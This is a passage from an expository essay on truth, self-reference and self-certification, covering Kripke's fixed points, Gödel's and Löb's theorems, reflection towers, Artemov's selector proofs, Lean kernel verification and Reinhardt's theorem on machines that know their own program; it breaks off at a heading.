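Kripke objected that people don't talk in levels. He used examples from Watergate, the scandal that ended Richard Nixon's presidency. Suppose John Dean, Nixon's former White House lawyer, asserts that everything Nixon says about Watergate is false, and Nixon asserts that everything Dean says about it is false. Each means to include the other's assertion, so each assertion would have to be at a higher level than the other, which is impossible. But we can often judge both. If Dean has said something else about Watergate that was true, Nixon's assertion is false. If everything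 else Nixon said about Watergate was also false, Dean's assertion is true. Two programs that check each other's verdicts would have the same problem with fixed levels.

### Languages that cannot form the liar

Some languages can define truth for their own sentences because they are too weak to form the liar sentence. The logician John Myhill (1950) constructed one in a paper reprinted in Bartlett's *Reflexivity* (1992).

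Myhill's system is about a function Φ of three numbers, due to the mathematician Rózsa Péter. With a suitable first number, Φ can compute any function in a large class. The system proves every correct equation of the form Φ(a, b, c) = d by calculation. From an equation, it can also prove that a number with a certain property exists. If Φ(3, 1, 4) is 9, for example, it can prove that there is a y such that Φ(3, y, 4) = 9. It has no words for "not" or "for every".

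The system can prove every true sentence it can express, so its truths are exactly its theorems. A program can print the codes of the theorems one after another, and for some fixed number m, Φ(m, y, 0) is the code printed at place y. The system can therefore express "the sentence with code x is true" as "there is a y such that Φ(m, y, 0) = x". It can't form the liar sentence because it has no "not", but this also means it can't reject anything. It also lacks "for every", so it can't state that all its theorems are true.

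Serény's example keeps "not" and "for every" but drops multiplication. The arithmetic of addition is deductively complete, and a program can determine whether any given sentence in it is provable. We can therefore go through all the expressions in order, giving each provable sentence the next unused even number as its code and every other expression the next unused odd number. For example, "7 + 5 = 12" might get the code 46 and "7 + 5 = 13" the code 47. The language can then express "the sentence with code x is true" as "there is a y such that y + y = x". This holds for 46, which is 23 + 23, and fails for 47.

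The definition is adequate, but the program already judged each sentence when it assigned the sentence a number, and the definition only picks out the label the program attached. With these codes, addition can't express the step from a formula to its diagonalisation, because if it could, the language would contain the liar sentence.

A language can also define truth for only some of its sentences. The logician Azriel Levy sorted the formulas of set theory into numbered classes and showed that each class contains a formula that defines truth for the sentences in that class. The liar paradox doesn't arise because a class can contain a formula without containing its negation. Every sentence of set theory is equivalent to one in some class, but no single formula defines truth for all the classes.

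### Kripke's construction

Kripke wanted a language with a single word "true" that applies to sentences containing that word. He allowed some sentences to be *undefined*, meaning neither true nor false. "Not S" is undefined when S is. "S or R" is true if either is true, even if the other is undefined. It is false if both are false, and otherwise undefined.

Take these four sentences:

- A: 7 + 5 = 12.
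- B: A is true.
- C: B is true, or L is true.
- L: L is not true.

At the start, "true" is undefined for every sentence. In each round we evaluate the sentences we can, and in the next round "true" applies to those we found to be true.

| Round | A | B | C | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | undefined | undefined | undefined |
| 2 | true | true | undefined | undefined |
| 3 | true | true | true | undefined |
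| 4 | true | true | true | undefined |

In the first round we can judge A because it doesn't contain the word "true". A's value lets us judge B, and B's value lets us judge C, even though one part of C is still undefined. L never gets a value, because we would already need L's value to work it out.

No round reverses an earlier verdict, because the rules give a sentence a value only if filling the remaining gaps could not change it. A full language may need infinitely many rounds. For example, the statement that A, "A is true", "'A is true' is true" and so on are all true cannot be declared true until every finite round is over. We then pool the results and continue. Eventually there are no sentences left to add, so the process stops. At that point, which Kripke called a *fixed point*, "true" applies to exactly the sentences that are true. S and "S is true" are then both true, both false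 or both undefined.

Kripke called a sentence *grounded* if it gets a truth value in this process. Nixon's and Dean's assertions are grounded if the facts about their other statements are as described above. Neither speaker has to choose a level in advance.

"This sentence is true" is ungrounded, like the liar, but we can start the process by assuming that it is true, or by assuming that it is false, and reach a fixed point either way. Kripke defined a paradoxical sentence as one that, like the liar, has no truth value in any fixed point.

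One drawback is that "L or not L" is undefined, although every sentence of this form is true in ordinary logic. Kripke's method also works with other rules for gaps. Under one proposed by the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, a sentence is true if it would be true however we filled the gaps. "L or not L" is then true, although neither L nor "not L" is. With this rule, the language can state that every sentence provable in pure logic is true, and that statement is itself true.

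### The revenge of the liar

Kripke's process never makes L true, so L is not true. But "L is not true" is the sentence L, which is undefined. We have therefore stated a fact about Kripke's language that we can't state in that language. Philosophers call this kind of difficulty *revenge*.

Adding the word "undefined" to the language doesn't help, because the language can then form the sentence "This sentence is false or undefined". If that sentence is true, it is false or undefined. If it is false or undefined, what it states is correct, so it is true.

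Kripke suggested *closing off* the word "true" after reaching a fixed point, which means counting "S is true" as false for every S that isn't true there. The liar sentence L, which is "L is not true", then becomes true. But "L is true" is now false, so L and "L is true" are not equivalent. The word "true" still describes the language as it was before the closing off, so defining truth for the new language requires a metalanguage. Kripke concluded that "the ghost of the Tarski hierarchy is still with us", and he doubted that anyone could build a universal language. He regarded his construction as a model of how people use "true" before they start thinking about paradoxes.

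In *How to Conquer the Liar*, Čulina treats closing off as the right answer. The construction starts from the largest fixed point that makes no arbitrary choices, which leaves "This sentence is true" undefined. The original valuation fails for L, and we can state that failure in the closed-off language. This explains why "L is not true" seems both meaningless and correct, because "true" has shifted in meaning. But the account doesn't give one meaning of "true" that covers everything.

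The *revision theory*, which the philosophers Anil Gupta and Hans Herzberger developed in the early 1980s, does not use gaps. We guess which sentences are true, use that guess to work out whether each sentence is true, and take the results as the next guess. If we first guess that none of the four sentences is true, the first round makes A and L true and B and C false. From the second round on, A, B and C are true, while L alternates between false and true. Whatever the starting guess, A, B and C eventually stay true and L keeps alternating.

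This describes well what happens when people think about the liar. But the equivalences now link each round to the one before it, so L and "L is true" never have the same value in the same round. The revenge sentence is "This sentence never settles on true". If the language could express that sentence, it would be false if it settled on true and true if it didn't. So "settles on true" has to belong to a metalanguage.

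The philosopher Graham Priest accepts that the liar is both true and false. This view is called *dialetheism*, and it lets a language keep all the equivalences. It requires a change of logic, because in standard logic a single contradiction proves everything. Blocking that step isn't enough, as another sentence shows:

If this sentence is true, then 7 + 5 = 13.

Take the sentence "If this sentence is true, then 7 + 5 = 13". Suppose it is true. Then what it states holds, and since we have supposed that it is true, 7 + 5 = 13 follows. So if the sentence is true, then 7 + 5 = 13, which is what the sentence states. The sentence is therefore true, and 7 + 5 = 13. This is *Curry's paradox*. It uses only ordinary reasoning with "if" and the equivalence between the sentence being true and what it states, so a dialetheist, who holds that some sentences are both true and false, has to restrict that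 reasoning as well. Dialetheism also weakens certificates, because a certificate that a verdict is true doesn't rule out that the verdict is also false.

### Certifying verdicts without a general definition

None of this casts doubt on a correct verdict about an ordinary sentence, and a program can still certify the sum-checker. Arithmetic can define truth for sums, so "for every sum x, if the sum-checker prints TRUE for x, then x is true" is a single sentence of arithmetic, and the proof about columns and carries establishes it. Arithmetic can also express the same claim about a program that judges only sentences with at most ten uses of "for every". The definition of truth for those sentences uses "for every" more than ten times, so it is not among the sentences that program judges.

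The difficulty arises when a program judges sentences of every complexity in its own language. Its makers can state in that language that it is right about any given sentence, for example by writing "if the program prints TRUE for '7 + 5 = 12', then 7 + 5 = 12". They can also cover all sentences up to a fixed complexity at once. But they can't define truth in the language for all of its sentences, so they can't use such a definition to state in one sentence that every verdict is correct. Whether the program could prove the statements it can express is a separate question.

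A richer language can define truth for the original language, but the definition doesn't provide a way to check the program's verdicts. Under Tarski's definition, "for every x, F(x)" is true if every number satisfies F, and nobody can go through every number. An engineer who uses the richer language still needs a proof that the program is right. The richer language can't define its own truth either, but this matters only if someone asks the engineer to certify the proof as well.

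## Whether a system can certify its own reliability, or needs a stronger one

To certify a theorem-proving system, an engineer can start with the modest claim that it never proves a contradiction. This claim needs no definition of truth, because it only concerns which strings of symbols the system's rules can produce. Each proof can be given a code number, so arithmetic can express the claim as "no number is the code of a proof of 0 = 1". The next question is whether the system can prove this about itself.

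The usual test case is *Peano arithmetic*, which has the standard axioms for adding and multiplying whole numbers, plus the principle of *induction*. Induction lets the system conclude that every number has a property if 0 has it and if, whenever a number has it, the next one does too. The proof about columns and carries used induction on the number of columns. Below, Prov(⌜A⌝) stands for the formula "some number is the code of a proof of A", and Con stands for "not Prov(⌜0 = 1⌝)", which states that the system is consistent.

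### Gödel's second theorem

Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent formal system containing enough arithmetic can't prove its own Con. The proof, which Gaifman outlines, has four steps:

1. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence G for which the system proves "G if and only if not Prov(⌜G⌝)". G in effect states that the system can't prove it.
2. Suppose the system proves G. Checking a proof is mechanical and arithmetic can do it, so the system also proves Prov(⌜G⌝). But from G it gets "not Prov(⌜G⌝)", which is a contradiction. So if the system is consistent, it doesn't prove G.
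3. Step 2 is elementary reasoning about finite strings, and the system can carry it out using code numbers. It therefore proves "if Con, then not Prov(⌜G⌝)", and so "if Con, then G".
4. If the system also proved Con, it would prove G, and by step 2 it would be inconsistent.

Arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, but this is no reason to doubt it. Such a proof wouldn't have been very reassuring, since an inconsistent system would also prove its own consistency.

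A consistent system can prove that it is inconsistent. Let Con be the statement that Peano arithmetic is consistent, and suppose we add "not Con" to Peano arithmetic as an axiom. If Peano arithmetic is consistent, the new system is too, because a contradiction in it would give a proof of Con from the old axioms, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. The new system proves that 0 = 1 can be derived in Peano arithmetic. Since it contains all the old axioms, it also proves that 0 = 1 can be derived from its own. No such derivation exists, because the new system is consistent, so what it proves about itself is false.

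### Löb's theorem

The owner of a machine wants more than consistency. They want a *reflection principle*, a statement that whatever the system proves is true. Arithmetic can state the principle one sentence at a time:

if Prov(⌜A⌝), then A.

Con is in effect the case where A is 0 = 1. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb worked out which of these statements a system can prove about itself. If a system proves "if Prov(⌜A⌝), then A", then it already proves A. Pakhomov, Rathjen and Rossegger (2024), in *Feferman's completeness theorem*, point out that this is really Gödel's second theorem in another form, which gives a short proof:

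1. Suppose a system S proves "if Prov(⌜A⌝), then A".
2. Let S* be S with "not A" as an extra axiom. S* proves "not Prov(⌜A⌝)", which states that S doesn't prove A.
3. S* is inconsistent exactly when S proves A, since deriving a contradiction from "not A" is a way of proving A. S* can prove this fact too, so S* proves that S* is consistent.
4. By Gödel's second theorem, S* is inconsistent. So S proves A.

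If a system proves the reflection principle for every sentence, it proves every sentence, including false ones such as 7 + 5 = 13. A consistent system can prove the principle only for sentences it can already prove, so proving the principle adds no further assurance that those sentences are true.

The result is different for a particular proof. For any given number n, the system can prove "if n is the code of a proof of A, then A". If n codes a proof of A, the system can prove A by following that proof. If it doesn't, the system can prove that by checking n. *Properties of Selector Proofs* (Gadsby, 2025) credits Gödel with noticing this. The system can therefore confirm the conclusion of any particular proof it is given, but it can't prove in advance that if A has a proof, then A is true.

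### A separate assessor

A richer system can certify a weaker one. Set theory, for example, can define truth for arithmetic, so it can prove by the usual argument that Peano arithmetic is sound and therefore consistent. Gaifman notes that a computer can carry out this argument too, if it proves theorems in the richer system. But set theory can't prove its own consistency, and an engineer who doubts arithmetic probably doubts set theory more.

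The assessor doesn't have to be stronger in every way. In 1936, Gerhard Gentzen proved the consistency of Peano arithmetic using very elementary arithmetic and one extra principle, that a certain very long ordering has no endless descending sequence. Peano arithmetic can't prove this principle, but it does prove some things that elementary arithmetic with the principle can't.

Two consistent systems can't certify each other either, if both contain enough arithmetic. Suppose S proves that T is consistent and T proves that S is consistent. Then S can prove that if S is inconsistent, so is T. An inconsistent S would have a proof of 0 = 1, and T could check that proof and so prove that S is inconsistent, contradicting T's proof that S is consistent. Since S also proves that T is consistent, S proves its own consistency, so it is inconsistent by Gödel's second theorem.

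### Towers of assessors

If every assessor needs another, we could keep adding them. Turing studied this idea in a 1939 paper on systems of logic. Level 0 is Peano arithmetic, and each new level adds the reflection principle for the level below. Pooling the axioms of all the finite levels gives level ω (omega), the first level after them. Adding the reflection principle for level ω gives level ω + 1, and so on.

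Each reflection principle has to mention a program that lists the axioms of the level below. At level ω, many different programs list the same axioms, and it matters which one we choose. Turing proved that for any true statement of the form "every number passes this mechanical test", some choice makes level ω + 1 prove it. Take the statement that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and suppose it is true. A simplified version of Turing's method goes like this:

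1. A program P lists the axioms of level 0, then level 1, and so on. Before each new level, it tests one more even number.
2. If no test ever fails, P lists exactly the axioms of level ω. If a test fails, P adds the axiom "the system that P lists is consistent". (By Kleene's recursion theorem, P can refer to its own text.)
3. If a test fails, the system therefore proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's second theorem it is inconsistent. Peano arithmetic can prove this "if" statement.
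4. Level ω + 1 adds the reflection principle for the system that P lists, which implies that the system is consistent. It follows that no test ever fails.

This proves the statement about primes, but it doesn't help someone who doesn't know whether the statement is true. If some even number failed the test, the same construction would still produce a proof, but the system it came from would be inconsistent. To know that P lists level ω, we must already know that every even number passes.

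Turing conjectured that a tower of this kind could reach every true sentence of arithmetic. According to Pakhomov and colleagues, Solomon Feferman refuted this in 1962 for the reflection principle Turing used, but proved it for a stronger one, *uniform reflection*:

for every x, if the system proves F(x), then F(x).

Suppose a level can prove that the level below it proves F(n) for every number n. Uniform reflection then gives "for every x, F(x)". Feferman used this to imitate a rule with infinitely many premises, which infers "for every x, F(x)" from the separate cases F(0), F(1), and so on. *Reducing ω-model reflection to iterated syntactic reflection* (2021) explains that the imitation works only if the levels are described in a carefully selected way.

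The towers needn't be very tall. Pakhomov and colleagues prove that ω + 1 levels are enough for any true sentence of the form "for every x there is a y such that for every z, F(x, y, z)", where F is a mechanical test. Sentences with more alternations between "for every" and "there is" may need an endless series of endless runs of levels, or an endless series of such series. The height depends on the form of the sentence, not on how hard it is to prove, because the proof relies mostly on the choice of description.

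A single route through the levels can also reach every truth of arithmetic, but *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) points out that identifying such a route is harder than identifying those truths. A machine that always added the reflection principle in the natural way would keep getting stronger, but it would have no general method for choosing the unnatural descriptions that Feferman's theorem relies on.

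### Weak systems that certify themselves

The logician Dan Willard found consistent systems that prove their own consistency, and published a general account of them in 2001. They avoid Gödel's theorem because they can't prove that every pair of numbers has a product, though they can verify single cases, such as that 6 times 7 is 42. Without the general fact, they can't prove that numbers grow fast enough to code all the proofs that step 3 of Gödel's argument needs.

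Willard's systems have a further limitation besides the loss of a fact about multiplication. They prove their own consistency because it is one of their axioms. This axiom refers to the whole list of axioms, including itself, and states that no contradiction follows from them. The same kind of axiom can be added to any system, but in Peano arithmetic it would produce a contradiction. Willard proved that it is harmless in his systems by using stronger mathematics from outside them.

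### Artemov's proof in another form

The logician Sergei Artemov argues that Peano arithmetic can prove its own consistency, and that the standard formula, Con, is the wrong way to state it. Artemov first made the case in *The Provability of Consistency* (2019). The full version, *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency* (Artemov, 2024), draws on the mathematician David Hilbert's call for consistency proofs in the 1920s. On Artemov's reading, Hilbert understood consistency as an infinite series of statements, one for each derivation D, that D doesn't contain a contradiction. To prove the series, we need to give a procedure that takes any D and produces a proof of the statement about D, and then prove that the procedure always works. Artemov calls this a *selector proof*.

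Peano arithmetic has a truth definition for formulas of each level of complexity, so the procedure measures how complex the formulas in D are and picks a definition that covers them. It then goes through D line by line, showing that the axioms are true under this definition and that the rules preserve truth. The last line must therefore be true, so it isn't 0 = 1. Peano arithmetic can prove that this procedure always produces a correct proof, but it can't combine these proofs into a proof of Con, because no single truth definition covers every derivation.

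In *Provability of Consistency*, Artemov (2026) argues that Con is too strong. The axioms of Peano arithmetic also hold in structures that contain extra, infinitely large "numbers", and in some of these structures an extra number satisfies the formula for "proof of 0 = 1" without coding any real proof. He is right about these structures, but "for every x" also covers the extra numbers in the theorems of Peano arithmetic. If we read Con as a statement about ordinary numbers, it is true exactly when no real proof ends in a contradiction.

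A bigger problem is that a selector proof can be very easy to construct. In Artemov's example, a program checks whether a given number x codes a proof of 0 = 1. If x doesn't, the program writes out the check as a proof of that. If x does, the program uses the contradiction to prove that x isn't a proof of 0 = 1, since anything follows from a contradiction. Peano arithmetic can prove that this program always succeeds, but the program would succeed even if Peano arithmetic were inconsistent.

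Gadsby explains why Peano arithmetic can have a selector proof of its own consistency. Let Con be the statement that Peano arithmetic is consistent. If F is a mechanical test, Peano arithmetic has a selector proof of F exactly when it proves "if Con, then for every x, F(x)". When F(x) is "x is not a proof of 0 = 1", this becomes "if Con, then Con", which Peano arithmetic proves trivially. The same theorem limits the method. Peano arithmetic has selector proofs of consistency for some slightly stronger systems, but not for Peano arithmetic with Con added.

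Artemov answers that the trivial program doesn't count, because the selector must have a genuine mathematical argument behind it. Formalising the argument only shows that it uses nothing from outside Peano arithmetic. He adds that Gödel's approach needs a similar judgement, since a system can prove certain trick formulas for its own consistency. This is a fair reply, but it means that the informal argument, rather than the formal proof, certifies the system, and somebody has to assess that argument.

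Artemov also concludes that the result removes a supposed logical barrier to artificial intelligence that verifies itself. It shows that a machine can have a general method for proving that each of its derivations does not end in a contradiction such as 0 = 1. But anyone can check this for a given derivation by reading its last line. The machine's owner wanted a guarantee that also covers derivations nobody has seen yet, and a selector proof provides one only if the owner trusts what Peano arithmetic proves.

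### Proof checkers that check themselves

Mathematicians now rely on machines to certify proofs that are too long to read. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of the AI company Anthropic announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, which he had found with the company's model Claude. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that the proof takes about 17 million lines in Lean, a programming language for proofs. A small part of Lean called the *kernel* checks every step, so people have to trust the kernel but not whoever found the proof.

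In 2006, John Harrison used the proof checker HOL Light to verify a detailed model of its own kernel, which is about 400 lines long. The model left out the part that introduces definitions. By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent logic of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so Harrison varied the axioms. Using the ordinary axioms, he proved that the logic is consistent without the axiom that an infinite set exists. He then added an axiom that provides a much larger set, and proved that the full logic is consistent. Each proof therefore used stronger axioms than those of the logic it proved consistent.

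*Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) describes a similar project for Lean, a complete kernel written in Lean itself. It was 20% to 50% slower than the official kernel, which is written in C++, and could check all of Lean's main mathematical library. Lean can prove theorems about programs written in Lean, so it can in principle prove that this kernel follows Lean's rules, and Carneiro reports the first steps towards that. Gödel's theorem doesn't rule out such a proof, but it does imply that if Lean's rules never lead to a contradiction, Lean can't prove this without further axioms.

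Kernels do have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a problem about sequences of whole numbers. Lean accepted it because of a fault in how its kernel handled certain nested definitions. According to the developers' account, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of False, Lean's name for a contradiction, and the developers released a fix for review an hour after the report. A kernel with a bug like this would also accept a "proof" that it has no bugs.

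A second kernel, written by different programmers, is a better safeguard. Hindustan Times notes that a bug in one version is unlikely to be in another. This is usually true of accidental errors, but less so when someone is looking for bugs to exploit. According to Lean's release notes (2026), nanoda, an independently written checker, didn't have the July bug. But Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit that bug in Lean and a different one in nanoda. In another case that Lean documents, both checkers accepted the same bogus proof, though the developers believe Carneiro's kernel would have rejected it.

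### What a Lean check certifies

On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, which Leslie Valiant had conjectured in 1979. The proofs concern the *permanent* of a square table of numbers, which is ad + bc for a table with rows a, b and c, d. They show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate it grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size. Anthropic's paper has about 70 pages, and its Lean version has about 73,000 lines, according to kv.by's *ИИ Claude заявил о решении очередной математической задачи*. Three independently written checkers accepted the Lean version, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026).

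The checkers certify that the theorem written in the Lean files follows from the axioms by Lean's rules. According to Anthropic's documentation, described in NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*, this doesn't automatically show that the theorem in the files is the one in the paper. Suppose a file defined a calculation as a series of additions and omitted multiplication. The theorem would then be much easier to prove, and every kernel would accept the proof, but the theorem wouldn't be Valiant's conjecture. Somebody has to compare the definitions with what mathematicians mean by them. This is far less work than checking the proof, because only the definitions in the final statement matter.

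A reader also has to check what the proof assumes. Lean can print the axioms behind any theorem. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* records that Claude's formalisation of August 2026 used only Lean's three standard axioms and contained no "sorry", Lean's marker for a missing proof. By contrast, a demonstration by the security company Trail of Bits, *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), relies on a fourth axiom, which makes the result depend on Lean's compiler as well as its kernel.

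The check can't certify the standard axioms themselves, but set theory provides another outside way to assess them. In a 2019 thesis, Carneiro proved that Lean's logic at the time was consistent if set theory remains consistent when we add axioms for certain very large infinite sets.

### Do the theorems apply to language models?

Some recent papers apply these theorems directly to AI models. Majumdar (2026), in *Diminishing Returns in Expanding Generative Models and Gödel–Tarski–Löb Limits*, considers a series of ever larger models, each with a "reasoning component" that is a formal system. Each system is consistent, contains enough arithmetic, and has axioms that a program can list. So each system leaves some sentence neither proved nor refuted, and none can prove its own reflection principle for every sentence. These conclusions hold for the formal systems, but Majumdar assumes that the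 models contain such systems and doesn't show that any network does.

Majumdar then argues that because the formal system doesn't settle the sentence, the whole model can't solve it. This doesn't follow, since the formal system solves only some of the tasks that the model solves, and the model might answer in another way, for instance by using a stronger system. The paper's other main result, that gains from making models larger must shrink towards zero, doesn't use logic. It assumes that larger models never lose an ability and that the set of tasks is fixed. The share of tasks solved then can't fall or go above 100%, so the gains must eventually shrink, whether the share levels off at 60% or at 99.9%.

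Buono (2026), in *A Non-Formulable Theorem*, claims more broadly that every consistent and sufficiently expressive finite system of rules, including a language model, has a theorem about its own limits that it can't produce by itself. Buono argues that each rule only rewrites a piece of text, so the rules can't lead to a conclusion about all the rules together. But Peano arithmetic also works by local rules, and step 3 of Gödel's proof shows that it can prove a theorem about its own limits, namely that if Peano arithmetic is consistent, it can't prove G. It can't prove that it is consistent. Buono also states that a program can always decide whether a sentence is derivable, because it can list all the derivations. Listing them will eventually find any derivation that exists, but the search may never end if there isn't one. For expressive systems like Peano arithmetic, no program can decide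 every case.

For Gödel's second theorem and Löb's theorem to apply to a language model's own verdicts, the model would have to meet several conditions:

1. There is a definite set of sentences that it accepts, and a program could list them. A model with fixed weights could meet this condition, but only once someone has decided what counts as accepting a sentence. A model may print TRUE for a sentence and FALSE for the same sentence in different words.
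2. It accepts whatever follows from the sentences it accepts. If it accepts A and "if A, then B", it also accepts B.
3. It never accepts both a sentence and its negation.
4. It accepts enough arithmetic, for numbers of any size. A model that can only read texts up to a fixed length can't even take in most sentences, so it would need unlimited outside memory.
5. It can express "I accept A", and it reasons correctly about this. Whenever it accepts A, it accepts that it accepts A, and it accepts general versions of this condition and the second one.

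Nobody has shown that any language model meets all five conditions. We could work around the second by adding every logical consequence of what the model accepts, as Gaifman does for programs that prove theorems. But if the model accepts even one contradiction, this adds every sentence, and Gödel's theorem no longer applies. Gaifman also warns against talking about the Gödel sentence of a computing machine in general, because a Gödel sentence belongs to a particular deductive system or theorem prover. He leaves open how far the argument extends to a computer that keeps receiving information from its surroundings.

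Failing the conditions of Löb's theorem doesn't make a model better at certifying itself. The theorem doesn't apply to a program that prints "all my answers are correct" after every answer, because the program prints that sentence without proving it.

The theorems do apply when a model writes proofs in Lean and its owner accepts only those that a correct kernel has checked. Every accepted answer is then a theorem of Lean, so if Lean's logic is consistent, the model can't produce an accepted proof of its consistency from the standard axioms, however much it is trained. The owner could allow an extra axiom, and the model might then find a proof, but the owner would have to decide whether to trust the axiom. The model could also give good reasons in English for thinking that Lean is consistent, which Gödel's theorem doesn't prevent, but the kernel couldn't check them.

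## Whether a machine can know its own program and know that it is right

In 1972 Gödel asked whether there is anything paradoxical in the idea of a machine that knows its own program completely. The recursion theorem answers part of this, since it lets a program obtain its own complete text and calculate with it. But we might also expect someone who knew a theorem-proving program completely to know whether its theorems are true, and Gödel suspected that the difficulty lay there. *Do the Self-knowing Machines Dream of Knowing their Factivity?*, by Aldini, Fano and Graziani, quotes a remark he made the same year. He thought that a machine equivalent to human mathematical intuition might exist, and that people might even discover it by experience, but that they would not be able to prove that it was equivalent, or even that all its theorems about whole numbers were correct.

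### Lucas, Penrose and Benacerraf

In *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, a paper he read in Oxford in October 1959, J. R. Lucas argued from Gödel's theorems that no machine can match a human mind. A theorem-proving machine corresponds to a formal system. If that system is consistent, it can't prove its Gödel sentence, which in effect states that the sentence itself can't be proved in the system. Lucas held that a person can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that the sentence is true. He pictured a game in which a mechanist, who thinks that minds are machines, produces a machine and Lucas names something it can't do. The mechanist may add the unprovable sentence to the machine, or a device that keeps adding such sentences, but the new machine has a Gödel sentence of its own. The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989).

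As with Polanyi's argument at Manchester, the person has to know that the machine is consistent, and this can be very hard. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, gives the example of Peano arithmetic with the Riemann hypothesis as an extra axiom. The hypothesis is equivalent to a statement that every number passes a certain mechanical test. If some number failed, the calculation showing this would be a proof in Peano arithmetic and would contradict the new axiom, so the enlarged system is consistent exactly when the hypothesis is true. In 2018 nobody knew whether the hypothesis was true, so nobody knew whether the system was consistent. Someone who could tell whether any given system is consistent could answer every question of this form, which no machine can do. Lucas can't assume at the start that minds can.

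The philosopher Paul Benacerraf, in *God, the Devil, and Gödel* (1967, reprinted 2003), noticed that Lucas also has to receive the machine in the right form. Writing down a Gödel sentence takes the program. Someone who only watches theorems come out of a sealed box can't do it, and there may be no way at all to discover the program if the box is oneself. Benacerraf rebuilt the argument to find out what it does prove. Let W be a program, and suppose that:

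- Lucas can prove that W's theorems include basic arithmetic.
- Lucas can prove that everything W proves follows from things he can prove himself.
- W proves everything that follows from what Lucas can prove.

Lucas can't prove falsehoods, in the sense of "prove" that his argument needs, so everything that follows from what he can prove is consistent. All W's theorems follow from what he can prove, so W is consistent. This reasoning is itself a short proof, and since Lucas has W's program, he can write its conclusion, "W is consistent", as a sentence of arithmetic. Lucas can therefore prove that sentence, and so W proves it too. But by Gödel's second theorem, W is then inconsistent, which is a contradiction.

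At least one of the three assumptions is therefore false. Lucas rejected the assumption that W proves everything he can. Benacerraf replied that Lucas might be a machine like W but be unable to prove the other things about it, perhaps because the program is too complicated for him to find out what it is.

Gödel made a similar point in a 1951 lecture. If some program produced all the mathematics that humans can prove, he said, we could never know with mathematical certainty that everything it produced was correct. We would then mistake our failure to understand ourselves for inexhaustible power. He thought his theorems established only that either the human mind surpasses every machine or there are problems about whole numbers that humans could never solve by proof. Privately he was convinced of the first, but he did not think he could prove it.

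### A symbol for knowledge

Benacerraf's "I can prove" is an ordinary English phrase, and it isn't obvious which properties it has. In the 1980s the logician William Reinhardt and others replaced it with a symbol, K, which they added to the language of arithmetic. K(7 + 5 = 12) means that the machine knows that 7 + 5 = 12. K can also go in front of a sentence that already contains it, so K(K(7 + 5 = 12)) means that the machine knows that it knows this. The usual axioms are:

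- *Logic*: the machine knows every truth of pure logic.
- *Inference*: if it knows "if A, then B" and it knows A, it knows B.
- *Factivity*: if it knows A, then A.
- *Introspection*: if it knows A, it knows that it knows A.
- *Arithmetic*: it knows the axioms of Peano arithmetic.

In the full theory, *epistemic arithmetic*, the machine also knows that the other principles hold, including factivity. A knower counts as a machine if some program can list all the sentences it knows.

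A machine can satisfy factivity without knowing that it does. *A Dichotomy in Machine Knowledge* (Alexander, 2011) illustrates this with some machines that don't satisfy all the axioms. A machine that lists nothing is factive because its list contains no falsehoods, while one that lists every sentence is not factive. A machine that lists exactly the consequences of Peano arithmetic is factive but doesn't know it, since "if K(A), then A" doesn't follow from axioms about numbers alone.

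This is knowledge only in a thin sense, because every sentence on a factive machine's list counts as known, even if it is there because the designer made a lucky guess. The axioms also require the machine to know every truth of logic, and Koellner points out that most of these have more symbols than the observable universe has particles.

### The knower paradox

David Kaplan and Richard Montague published a relative of the liar paradox in 1960 that threatens any machine of this kind. A simplified version of their *knower paradox* uses this sentence:

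N: The machine does not know N.

Suppose the machine knows N. Whatever it knows is true (factivity), so N is true, which means the machine doesn't know N. This contradicts the supposition, so the machine doesn't know N. That is what N states, so N is true. This proof of N uses only logic and factivity. If the machine knows both, it can go through the same proof, and so it knows N after all.

The liar paradox requires a word "true" that applies to a sentence exactly when the sentence holds. The knower paradox starts with a weaker assumption, that every known sentence is true, and doesn't require every true sentence to be known. To reach a contradiction, it also assumes that the machine knows that everything it knows is true and can reason from this.

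Epistemic arithmetic avoids the paradox by treating K as an *operator*, which goes in front of a sentence as "not" does. A *predicate*, such as "is even", applies to numbers, including the code numbers of sentences. The diagonal lemma makes self-referring sentences out of predicates, so it can't make N out of an operator. Koellner explains that logicians have little choice but to use an operator, because Montague and others showed that under fairly general conditions the same axioms lead to a contradiction if K is a predicate.

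This may look like a trick of grammar. It also stops working once the machine knows its own program.

### Reinhardt's theorem

Suppose the machine is program number e. Arithmetic can express "program e lists the sentence with code x", and this is a predicate of numbers. A machine that knows it is program e knows, for every sentence A, that K(A) holds if and only if program e lists A. It can therefore replace K with a predicate, and the paradox comes back. Reinhardt proved in the mid-1980s that a machine satisfying the axioms can't know both its own program and its own factivity. Alexander gives a short proof:

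1. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence D for which arithmetic proves "D if and only if program e does not list D".
2. The machine is program e, so it knows D if and only if program e lists D. It follows that the machine knows D if and only if D is false.
3. Suppose D is false. Then the machine knows D, and by factivity D is true. So D can't be false, and it must be true.
4. This reasoning used logic, arithmetic, factivity and the fact that the machine is program e. If the machine knows all of these, it knows D.
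5. But if the machine knows D, then by step 2 D is false, which contradicts step 3.

Only step 4 requires the machine to know that it is factive, while step 3 just requires it to be factive. So if a factive machine knows its program but doesn't know that it is factive, the proof stops at step 3, where D is true but the machine can't know it. An outsider who has the program and trusts the machine can know D.

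### Knowing that one is truthful

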